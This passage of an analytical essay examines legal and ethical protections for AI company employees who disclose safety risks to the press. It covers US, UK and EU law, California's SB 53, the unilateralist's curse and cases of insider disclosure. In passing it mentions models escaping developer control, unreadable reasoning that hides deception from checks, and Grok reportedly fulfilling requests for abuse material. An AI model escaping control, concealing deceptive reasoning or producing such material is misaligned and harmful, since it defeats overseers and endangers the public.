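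| Required belief | None stated | Reasonable belief that the disclosure is in the public interest and the information is substantially true | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the Directive's scope |
| Prior steps | An adequate anonymous process, once one exists | Usually a report to the employer or a prescribed person, unless the worker reasonably expects punishment or, where no prescribed person exists, the loss of evidence | A report to an authority, unless it would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work |
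| Deadline for a response | None | None fixed; the tribunal considers what was reasonable | Three months, or up to six for an authority |
| Emergency exception | None | Yes, if the problem is exceptionally serious | Yes, if the worker reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest |
| Limits on content | No unnecessary release of confidential information | No disclosure that is itself a crime, and no legal advice leaked by the lawyers who gave it; the disclosure must be reasonable overall | Only what the worker reasonably believes necessary to reveal the breach; rules on classified information and on legal and medical privilege still apply |
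| Who decides afterwards | Not stated; in practice the company, unless its promise is legally enforceable | An employment tribunal | A national court or other authority, which presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise |

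## What United States law protects and what a company's promise would add

An American who works for a private company can usually rely on whistleblower law only if she tells someone the law lists, such as a regulator, a member of Congress or a manager. The lists rarely include journalists. In Britain and the European Union, the law sometimes protects workers who go to the press after an earlier report has failed to bring action, but an American engineer generally has no such protection, however long she has waited. A company's promise would therefore make more difference to her than to a British or EU worker.

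LoMonte (2021) explains in *When a Leak Becomes a Lifeline* that the First Amendment restricts government employers but not private ones, so it does not help an employee of a private AI company who publishes confidential risk information.

### Government staff

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal civil servants. It protects "any disclosure" of information that an employee reasonably believes shows lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or waste, misuse of official power, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Because the Act does not limit who may receive the information, courts have applied it to disclosures to the press. It does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" or disclosures of information that an executive order keeps secret for reasons of defence or foreign affairs.

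The Supreme Court considered the first of these exclusions in the case of Robert MacLean, an air marshal at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In 2003 he attended a briefing on a specific threat to hijack passenger flights. He then learned that the TSA was cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas to save money, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). When a supervisor told him "nothing could be done", he contacted an MSNBC reporter. Members of Congress protested, and within 24 hours the TSA put the marshals back on the flights. It later fired MacLean for disclosing sensitive security information, as JD Supra's *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015) recounts.

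A TSA regulation prohibited the disclosure, but the court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority in *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015) that a regulation is not a "law" for the purposes of the exclusion. If it were, an agency could protect itself by issuing a regulation that prohibited all whistleblowing, according to Justia's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

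MacLean did roughly what the fourth principle describes. He raised his concern with his supervisor and, when that failed, told a reporter about the cancelled missions. The ruling came more than 11 years later, so even a government employee with a good case may wait a long time for protection.

A federal scientist who tests AI models could rely on this case, but perhaps not if she published a developer's technical methods. A separate federal statute, which does count as law, makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' trade secrets.

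### Employees who report corporate fraud

Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides audited the computer controls behind Boeing's financial reporting. In 2007 they told managers that they felt pressured to rate those controls favorably, and that outside contractors had too much authority over the audits. Neither man replied when a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* first called, because both hoped to solve the problem internally. Neumann later gave her an interview, and both sent her internal emails. Boeing fired them for breaking its rules on releasing information and talking to the media.

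The auditors sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars publicly traded companies from punishing employees for reporting fraud. The clause they cited protects reports to federal agencies, to Congress, and to supervisors or others in the company who can investigate. They argued that a newspaper article could bring the information to Congress or a regulator. Writing for the federal appeals court that covers California, Judge Silverman (2011) rejected this argument in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, reasoning that it would protect disclosures to almost anyone. He pointed to the Whistleblower Protection Act as proof that Congress knows how to protect disclosures to any recipient when it wants to.

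Kohn, the lawyer who thought the right-to-warn signatories had overstated the gaps in whistleblower law, represented an advocacy group in the case. The group argued that another clause of the Act might protect disclosures to the media, but the court declined to consider that argument because the auditors had not raised it.

The case also supports Saunders' warning that companies may define their secrets too broadly. Boeing's policy presumed that all its non-public information was "proprietary, confidential, and/or trade secret".

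### Talking to the press about working conditions

Labour law gives some employees a limited right to speak publicly. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together, or try to organise others, to improve their working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, counts interviews with journalists as protected activity, since workers may want public support against their employer. In 2020 the Board ruled unanimously that a hospital in Maine had broken the law by firing an employee for a critical letter in her local newspaper. If the Board takes up a complaint, its own lawyers pursue the case at no charge to the employee.

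The Act does not cover supervisors or independent contractors, and LoMonte notes that "supervisor" has a broad meaning, so a researcher who directs a small testing team might not qualify. The Act would probably protect members of a safety team who told a reporter that their managers rush them and punish people who complain, because those are working conditions. But it would be unlikely to protect them if they handed over the test results, because the danger a model poses to the public is not a working condition.

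### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers" that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. In January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

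SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm caused by the theft of a model's weights or by a loss of control over a model. Most safety staff probably qualify, but it's unclear whether, for example, everyone in information security does. The definition, which FindLaw reproduces, doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

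A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. But the risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

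- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition would therefore exclude a model that helped a human criminal carry out a huge cyberattack, and a model that killed hundreds of people in separate incidents. An employee may also find it very hard to estimate whether an accident that has never happened would injure 40 people or 60.

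The threshold matters less when the company has broken a legal duty. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency or to a suitable person in the company. The Institute for Law & AI explains that any employee can therefore report that her company is ignoring its framework or making misleading statements about its safety work. This partly answers Hilton's complaint about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, since skipping a test may now break the law as well as the company's promise, though the public might still not hear of it.

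Under Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, covered employees can take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or independent experts. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and no federal authority has established that it can deal with such risks.

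Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. But the channel does not reach the outside bodies the signatories wanted, so by their standard it is not an adequate process by itself.

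An employee can use the channel if she has a good-faith belief, but she needs reasonable cause for a retaliation claim under SB 53. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished her. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. An employee who sues can also win damages, lawyers' fees and a temporary order against the retaliation.

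Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed California's AI law. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version described protections for contractors as well as employees. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered advisers and board members. Winshell found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways protect more workers and more kinds of warning than California's law does.

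His criticism of the law's scope is fair, but he goes too far in concluding that it protects people only after harm has occurred. A catastrophic risk is by definition foreseeable, so a covered employee can report it before anyone is hurt. He also points out that SB 53 does not mention the loss of equity, but its ban on retaliation is general, and a court might well apply it to a company that cancelled someone's shares because of a protected report.

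Even the broader versions of SB 53 would not necessarily have helped employees who went to the press. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described one version as protecting disclosures to "proper authorities or management".

### New York's portal

In 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. According to Mondaq, her office can act under existing laws on data security and hacking. From January 2027 it can also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly.

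New York's general whistleblower law already covers "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", without California's threshold of 50 casualties, so a worker can report a danger that might kill one person. The law protects both employees and contractors, but only if they tell a supervisor or a public body. The portal makes the attorney general an obvious public body for AI workers to approach, but it does not give them any right to publish if the attorney general fails to act.

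### The bill in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be the first federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. It borrows the "substantial and specific danger" standard from the law for government staff and also covers dangers to national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet that standard. The bill would therefore cover many warnings that SB 53 leaves out, including those about risks that no law yet addresses.

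Under the bill described in Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, workers could take their concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double the pay she had lost. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, presents the bill as a remedy for agreements that discourage disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. It does not present the bill as a right to go to the press.

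In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500.

Congress could also weaken state protections. A draft bill from two House members includes its own whistleblower protections but would block state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. If the bill suspended SB 53's safety duties, employees could no longer report breaches of them.

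The laws and the pending bill treat a disclosure to a journalist as follows:

| Law | People protected | Subject | Does it protect telling a journalist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civil servants | Breaches of law, serious mismanagement, and substantial and specific dangers | Yes, unless a statute or executive order forbids the disclosure |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies | Fraud and breaches of securities rules | No, at least under the clause in the Boeing case |
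| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees who are not supervisors | Working conditions | Yes, as part of action with or for colleagues |
| California's section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Breaches of law | No |
| SB 53's own protections | Covered employees of frontier developers | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | No |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers | No |
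| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Breaches of federal AI law, security weaknesses, and substantial and specific dangers | No |

### Whether an employee could enforce the promise

None of these laws would protect an AI company's employee who told a reporter that a model was dangerous, so she would have to rely on the company's promise. Its value would depend heavily on where the company made it. Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A blog post or internal policy announcing the fourth principle might not change that. An employee who had relied on one might persuade a court to enforce it, but she would be risking her job and savings on an uncertain argument, and the company would probably reply that it had always been free to change its policies.

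She would have a much stronger claim if the company put the promise in her contract. The best place is the confidentiality agreement, since she would otherwise break it by going to the press. It could state that a disclosure meeting the fourth principle's conditions is not a breach, so the company would have no grounds to sue her for breach of contract. Her equity agreement would need a matching term, particularly if a parent company issued the shares. The company should also give up the right to withdraw the promise after she makes a disclosure.

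SB 53 might offer another way to enforce the promise. If a large frontier developer included the promise in its published framework and then broke it by punishing an employee, that could count as a failure to follow the framework and expose the company to the $1 million penalty. The idea is untested, and the company could argue that its treatment of leakers is not part of how it manages catastrophic risk.

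The contract should also name someone other than the company to decide whether an employee met the conditions. An independent arbitrator would be quicker than a court, but companies can use arbitration to keep disputes private. Sayidali and colleagues welcome the federal proposals' ban on making employees agree to arbitration before a dispute arises. A company that wanted people to trust its promise could let the employee choose between arbitration and a court.

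### What a company could and could not waive

A company may have several legal claims against a press source, as a recent case shows. Joshua Callington inspected suppliers for UL, an auditing company, and was a named source in a *New York Times* article about auditors who failed to detect migrant child labour. UL fired him and sued him for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, breach of his duty of loyalty, and wrongly taking its property. In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois accepted that he had spoken on a matter of public interest, but held that whistleblower laws did not establish a public policy protecting him from liability for giving confidential information to the newspaper, according to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025).

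The ruling makes the public policy exceptions in state law that Kohn points to less reassuring for AI employees. The judge noted that courts decline to extend the policy behind whistleblower laws to disclosures to the press.

These claims all belonged to UL, so it could have given them up. An AI company could likewise promise not to dismiss an employee, cancel her equity, demand damages or ask a court to silence her. It could reasonably limit the promise to material related to her concern. UL said Callington had moved more than 76,000 documents into his own possession, far more than most warnings would need.

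A company cannot waive criminal law, so prosecutors could still charge an employee who leaked classified files or broke into a colleague's account. The company's advance permission might make it harder to prove that she stole a trade secret, but she could not be sure of that when she went to the press. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for some confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, but not for giving the same material to a newspaper.

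The company also cannot waive other people's claims. A customer or business partner could sue if the leaked documents contained its data or secrets. An executive could sue for defamation if the employee falsely accused him of hiding test results. The company could offer to pay the employee's legal costs in such cases, but the signatories did not ask for that.

### Whether the promise would be credible

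Zvi reasonably doubts whether employees could believe such a promise. The company would have to keep it just after a disclosure had embarrassed its executives and perhaps driven away customers. Managers could wait six months and then dismiss the employee for poor performance, or stop giving her interesting work. Tides received a bad performance review, which he considered unjustified, before he contacted the reporter.

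Some penalties are much harder to disguise than others. A company that sues someone has to state its claim in court, and a signed waiver would give that person a strong defence. Cancelling vested shares also leaves a clear record. A promise not to sue or cancel vested equity could therefore be fairly credible. A promise not to dismiss someone is weaker because managers can invent another reason, and a promise about promotions or references from former colleagues would be weaker still.

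The company could make its promise about dismissal more credible by copying a rule from SB 53. Under that rule, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her punishment, her employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A contract could apply the same rule to disclosures to the press. Some employers would still get away with a pretext, but a manager who dismissed a researcher for poor performance after years of excellent reviews would need good records to justify it.

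Publicity can help employees where the law does not. OpenAI dropped its threat to vested equity within days of the Vox article, without a court order. A published promise would give journalists and colleagues something specific to hold a company to, provided employees were free to reveal how it had treated them. Public pressure would probably help a well-known researcher more than a junior engineer whose dismissal nobody reported.

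A promise that employees only partly believed might still serve the purpose Saunders and Ziegler had in mind, if it made a few more people willing to go public.

### If the engineer worked in San Francisco

Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer. As before, she reported through the company's anonymous channel, got no answer for 30 days, and then gave a reporter the summary of the unfinished test.

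She was in a strong legal position until she contacted the reporter. The company had promised the test in its published framework, so releasing the model before finishing the test may have breached SB 53. She could report that breach to the attorney general without showing that the model might kill more than 50 people. The company's silence may also have breached SB 53, which requires monthly updates to covered employees who use the channel.

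Her case would be weaker if the framework said only that the company "aims to" complete such tests. Before California passed SB 53, the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) warned against protecting only reports of broken company policies, because companies would then have a reason to write weaker policies. SB 53 reduces this problem by also protecting reports of catastrophic risks, but an engineer who cannot show such a risk still depends on how firmly her company worded its framework.

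She lost most of her protection when she gave the summary to the reporter. The company could fire her for the leak and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. It still could not punish her for the internal report, but she would struggle to prove that she was fired for the report rather than the leak. Boeing's auditors had also complained internally first, and that did not protect them. Waiting longer would not have helped her either. In France, she could have gained the right to go public if an authority had failed to respond, but in California she would have gained no such right if the attorney general had ignored her.

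If her contract had contained the fourth principle, and the company's channel had met the signatories' standard, she could have kept her job and shares and had a defence against the company's lawsuit. Others could still have sued her, for instance a biosecurity firm if the summary quoted test questions it had supplied in confidence.

If the company had sent a reasoned reply on day 20, it would have been less clear whether the promise protected her, because she and the company might disagree about whether the process had failed. She could still have gone to the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law. The same would have been true if another team had completed the test without her knowledge. If she had gone straight to the reporter when an adequate channel existed, neither California law nor the promise would have protected her.

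The pending federal bill would give her another safe option before going to the press. She could tell a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger, whatever the company's framework promised. The bill would not protect her for giving the test summary to the reporter.

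## The objection that one employee would decide alone

A company that wrote the fourth principle into its contracts would give up its power to punish some leaks, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the letter's signatories were making a serious error in asking for this. In remarks that Zvi reproduced, Achiam said that public discussion of the dangers of advanced AI was critically important. He did not oppose protecting whistleblowers, and said that most professions that manage risk end up with some protection for them. But he said the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will, based on their own judgement", and predicted that companies would respond by shutting those staff out of sensitive meetings. He also warned that some of the information could be dangerous in itself, which is a separate problem from who decides to release it.

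### Could staff disclose at will?

Achiam's phrase "at will" is inaccurate for a company that has an adequate process for raising concerns. Its employees could publish confidential information only after that process had failed, and only what was needed to explain a risk. A researcher who disliked a launch could not immediately post the design documents and claim protection.

He is closer to the truth about companies as they are now. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a policy that describes an adequate process, so if either accepted the fourth principle and changed nothing else, its staff could go to the press without reporting anything internally. The company could end that freedom at any time by creating an adequate process.

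Achiam's complaint about employees' "own judgement" is harder to answer. The signatories didn't say who would decide whether a concern is really about risk, whether the process has failed or whether a document is necessary. Saunders makes this problem slightly worse by asking companies not to retaliate against an employee who goes public "claiming the process has failed", which suggests that her claim might be enough. He expects fair and responsive processes to make this fallback unnecessary, but that doesn't settle who decides whether a process was fair.

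Hilton gave the main reason for not leaving the decision to the company, though he was explaining the letter and not replying to Achiam. An employee who finds that her company has broken a safety commitment may have nobody else to tell. He asked for protection for people who disclose their concerns "responsibly", a standard that the signatories did not define. He also hoped for support from people who work on fairness and other present harms, because he did not think the issue was limited to one kind of risk. The promise would therefore cover many more people than the safety staff Achiam mentioned.

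Achiam thought it would have been enough to request a narrower freedom to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material. But that rule would prevent an engineer who discovered an unfinished safety test from revealing that it was unfinished, though she could still say she was worried.

A better fix would leave the decision to publish with the employee, since any whistleblower has to make it herself, but have an arbitrator decide whether she is protected. The arbitrator would ask whether she had good grounds and whether the process had really failed, much as a British tribunal asks whether a disclosure was reasonable.

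### Would companies shut them out?

Achiam based his prediction on what he saw as an unwritten bargain. He said AI company staff had always been free to worry about catastrophe in public, and their leaders had even supported them, as long as they did not share confidential information. He thought the letter would upset that arrangement because product teams would not want someone in the room who had announced that she would "scuttle" their launch, or disparage it afterwards, if she felt morally obliged to.

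But an employee can try to stop a launch without telling any outsider. She can also criticise the launch later using only public facts, which Achiam's bargain already allows. The fourth principle matters only if she publishes what she learned in confidence.

Amanda Askell replied that colleagues at Anthropic had gone out of their way to bring her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay or stop the launch. They did not want to go ahead if there was a serious problem, and they trusted her to be reasonable. This is good evidence that companies do not always exclude people who can obstruct them. However, Askell was describing objections raised inside the company, and she did not say whether her colleagues would have invited her if they had thought she might talk to a reporter. Zvi thought anyone in the room who believed a launch was unsafe had a duty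 to try to stop it, but he also set a higher bar for breaking confidentiality.

Zvi also doubted that the bargain was as generous as Achiam described, since current OpenAI employees did not talk in public as if they could express views like his. Achiam later tested the bargain himself, after OpenAI subpoenaed more than seven nonprofits in 2025 for information about their funding and their discussions of SB 53. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* identifies him as an internal dissenter in that dispute, and AIWI describes such public dissent by a current OpenAI employee as rare.

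The signatories' later careers offer some reassurance. According to AIWI, Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic and Nanda leads a research team at Google DeepMind, so asking for the fourth principle evidently did not make them unemployable. But they had asked for a right to disclose secrets, which colleagues may find easier to forgive than actual disclosure. An employee can also keep her job but be left out of important meetings.

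If Achiam is right about those meetings, some of the harm would fall on safety work, because researchers who see less will catch fewer problems. Requiring employees to report a problem internally first and wait for an answer would reduce this harm. A product manager would have less to fear from a colleague if the company had a chance to fix the problem before anyone outside heard of it.

### The unilateralist's curse

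A company might suffer too many leaks even if every employee were careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each misjudges its value a little, some too high and some too low. The action goes ahead if even one of them favours it. The person with the highest estimate therefore decides, and that person is also the most likely to have overestimated.

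If each person has an independent chance *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people will do so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Bostrom and colleagues consider a clearly harmful action, with a true value of −1, when people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people deciding independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

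Suppose that 20 employees have seen the same test results, that publishing them would do more harm than good, and that each employee has an independent 5% chance of wrongly publishing. The chance that nobody publishes is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 64%. With only five employees it would be about 23%, and with 100 it would be above 99%. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to limit who sees sensitive results, which supports Achiam's prediction.

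The 5% is invented, but the example is useful for seeing how much different safeguards would help:

| Assumptions | Chance of a wrongful publication |
|---|---|
| 20 employees who judge independently | 64% |
| Four groups of five, with everyone in a group always agreeing | 19% |
| All 20 always agree | 5% |
| Independent judgements, but the company's reply to a first report changes half of the mistaken minds | 40% |
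| Independent judgements, but a reviewer with a veto stops four out of five wrongful publications | 13% |
| Both the first report and the reviewer | 8% |

Colleagues who read the same documents and talk to each other will not judge independently, so the true risk is probably lower than the formula suggests. But when people who share assumptions make a mistake, many of them make it at once, and a reporter who calls three of them for confirmation will hear the same error from each.

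Reporting to the company first helps because a good reply can correct a misunderstanding, such as the engineer's belief that nobody finished the test. A form letter helps much less. In the example, the reviewer makes the larger difference, but only because employees cannot publish without the reviewer's approval. The signatories wanted an independent organisation to receive concerns, but did not say that its opinion would bind anyone. All employees must also use the same reviewer. If each could approach a different one, the 13% would rise to 18%, because somebody might find a reviewer who made the same mistake. Relying on journalists as a safeguard has this weakness, since a source turned away by one newspaper can try another.

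Every safeguard can also stop a warning that the public needs. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, as any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. If a justified warning needed approval from three officials, and each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly blocking it, it would be blocked about 49% of the time. A company should therefore prefer one competent reviewer to a long chain of approvals.

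### What colleagues' silence means

The formula assumes that people act on their own impression and ignore what they might infer from their colleagues' silence. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, works out what a more reflective person would do. Her decision matters only if nobody else publishes. If equally well-informed colleagues have all chosen not to, they have probably seen a reason against it, so she should hesitate. But she cannot simply stay silent, because if everyone reasoned this way, she could infer nothing from their silence.

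The post's solution is for each person who favours publication to publish only some of the time. Suppose 15 people each judge correctly 75% of the time whether to publish, and that publishing wrongly is as bad as wrongly staying silent. Each person in favour should then publish with a probability of about 15%. If publication would be harmful, this reduces the chance that somebody publishes from nearly 99% to about 43%. A majority vote would reduce it to about 2%, so talking to colleagues is much better than guessing what they think.

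AI company staff, however, have other reasons to keep quiet, including the fear of losing their jobs. An employee who knows that her colleagues are frightened learns little from their silence. She would learn more from it if the company had credibly promised not to retaliate. If 19 colleagues had seen the same results and chosen not to speak when they safely could, she would have good reason to doubt herself.

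Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by discussing the evidence, following existing rules or holding a vote. They admit that this advice is awkward to apply to whistleblowing. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the US war in Vietnam. If he had imagined a vote among the officials who could have leaked them, he would presumably have concluded that he should not leak them. One of their answers is that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have favored publication.

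A vote among an AI company's employees would have a similar flaw, since many of them own shares and the people who would bear the risk would have no say. But the public cannot vote on a secret without learning it. An independent expert body could decide on the public's behalf, as long as the company did not choose its members.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that loyalty, conformity, lawsuits and lost promotions already discourage people from acting alone, and that a further rule of deference would mostly hold back progress. In fields that need particular caution, such as weapons technology, it says people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. It argues that people who urge restraint should point to specific harms instead of a general rule. Bostrom and colleagues accept that other pressures may have held back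 unilateral action so much that the curse did some good. The formula alone therefore cannot show that the fourth principle would produce too many disclosures, because there may be too few now.

### Leaving leakers to accept the consequences

Zvi thought Achiam had exaggerated, but he still would not ask companies to adopt the fourth principle. He wanted them to implement the first three in earnest and leave anything further to employees' consciences. If the danger were grave enough, an employee would break confidentiality and accept the consequences, and other people could decide afterwards whether to reduce those consequences. He called this "a duty to warn, rather than a right to warn", and conceded that he would ideally like something better. He thought companies should at least agree not to sue or blacklist the employee, which would make his approach less harsh than the present position.

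John Rawls took a similar view of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He described it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. He thought protesters who accept the legal consequences show that they are sincere and still respect the law in general. Readers likewise have some reason to believe a named employee who gives up her job to publish a warning. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up most of his family's wealth made people take him seriously. Zvi holds him up as someone who took a stand and accepted the consequences, though Kokotajlo did so without revealing confidential information.

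The comparison is limited because Rawls was writing about citizens of a nearly just democracy. They owe its laws some loyalty, but a company's confidentiality rules do not have the same authority. The company a leaker has accused would also choose her punishment, whereas a protester faces a judge.

Philosophers who write about whistleblowing put more weight on evidence than on sacrifice. Richard De George argued in his textbook *Business Ethics* that an employee may go public if her company's product threatens serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has exhausted the company's internal channels. In his view, she has a duty to go public only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that publicity will help. The fourth principle roughly follows his conditions for permissible whistleblowing, except that it does not require the harm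 to be serious. If an employee meets all five of De George's conditions, and so has a duty to speak out, it is hard to see why her company should be free to dismiss her for it.

Zvi's approach has the advantage of working in emergencies that no contract anticipates. An employee might have only a day to prevent a disaster, which is too little time for any process. Even with the fourth principle in place, she might have to break the rules and hope for mercy.

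As a general policy, though, the threat of dismissal deters people who are right as well as people who are wrong. Suppose that each of the 20 employees has a 5% chance of publishing when she shouldn't and a 10% chance of publishing when she should. The chance that at least one of them publishes is then 64% when they shouldn't and 88% when they should. If the fear of dismissal halved each employee's chance of publishing, those figures would fall to 40% and 64%. That would prevent some harmful leaks, but also some warnings the public needed.

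Fear would also affect some employees more than others. A famous researcher with savings and other job offers can accept the consequences, while a junior engineer whose visa depends on her employer may not be able to, even if her evidence is better. Zvi hopes others would soften the consequences later, but that helps her little because she has to decide before she knows whether they will.

A company could discourage careless leaks more precisely by punishing only unreasonable ones. The engineer could then reduce her risk of punishment by checking her facts, reporting internally and removing technical details. If the company would dismiss her however careful she was, she would have less to gain from taking these steps.

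### What insiders have done

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to an outsider. "Outside" includes regulators as well as the press, so the share who went straight to the public was probably smaller. Even so, the findings suggest that Achiam was right not to assume that people would try the internal channel first.

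At least 90% of these whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive. These figures may not hold for everyone who speaks out, because Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers and included only successful ones. The sample would therefore leave out people who raised a false alarm or were not believed. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, so many of them did accept the consequences.

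AIWI's database of cases at AI and technology companies has six entries about named people. Four of these people first raised the problem internally, including Shane Jones of Microsoft, who warned in 2024 that an AI image generator was producing violent and harmful content. Jones then went to regulators and the public. Microsoft changed the product, and he still works there.

Kokotajlo raised his concerns inside OpenAI before going public, although AIWI lists only external channels for him and the right-to-warn letter. He told the New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. When he went public, he revealed OpenAI's terms for departing employees and his loss of confidence in the company. Other former employees have also mostly offered arguments. According to Fortune, twelve of them asked to submit a brief in Elon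 Musk's lawsuit against Altman, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

Anonymous insiders have disclosed more. AIWI summarised 16 anonymous cases reported between March 2025 and February 2026, mostly through the press. Several concerned safety practices:

- Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and that testers sometimes examined earlier versions than the ones it released. METR, which had worked with OpenAI as an outside tester, corroborated the account.
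- An employee of Meta disclosed a 200-page internal policy that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.
- More than 30 current and former xAI workers described user requests for child sexual abuse material, some of which the company's chatbot Grok had fulfilled. xAI had filed no reports with the US centre that collects them in 2024.

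Other cases, such as delays to OpenAI's Stargate data centres and the departure of half of xAI's founders, had less to do with danger to the public. The fourth principle would probably not cover them, because the sources were mainly describing business problems.

Most of AIWI's 16 cases involved several sources, and only a few list a single insider. Those sources still had to decide for themselves whether to talk, but a reporter who speaks to eight people can compare their accounts, which gives some protection against one person's mistake. None of AIWI's summaries describes anyone publishing a model's weights or instructions for building a weapon. This is encouraging, but AIWI supports whistleblowers, did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts, and saw only what journalists chose to print. These cases can't show how often AI employees are wrong when they go public.

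Leaving people to accept the consequences does have a practical problem, because the cases show that most people try to avoid them by staying anonymous. AIWI counted more anonymous disclosures in one year than named ones in nearly a decade. Companies try to find the sources. A person familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's security team gave a special version of ChatGPT access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages, then fed it news articles to work out who could have seen the leaked information.

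An employee who expects such a search has a reason to avoid the internal channel, because her report would make her an obvious suspect when the story appeared. The threat of punishment may therefore encourage the kind of disclosure Achiam feared, in which one person decides alone and the company learns of the problem from a newspaper. The fourth principle would give her a reason to report internally first, because doing so would protect her if she later went public.

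## The objection that trade secrets would leak

Sometimes a safety concern is about a trade secret. Suppose a company discovers that its models become much more capable when they reason in a form that humans cannot read. One of its researchers thinks using this method is reckless, because staff can no longer check the reasoning for signs of deception. She can't explain her concern to a newspaper without describing it, and competitors who read the article can then try to copy the method.

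The same problem arises when a concern depends on a model's architecture or on an ability the company has not announced. The company cannot undo a disclosure, because information stops being a trade secret once it is public. Few employees could pay damages close to the cost of developing a training method, so the company depends on deterring disclosure. The fourth principle would weaken that deterrent. Competitors might also adopt the reckless method, and the researcher's warning would then spread the practice she wanted to stop.

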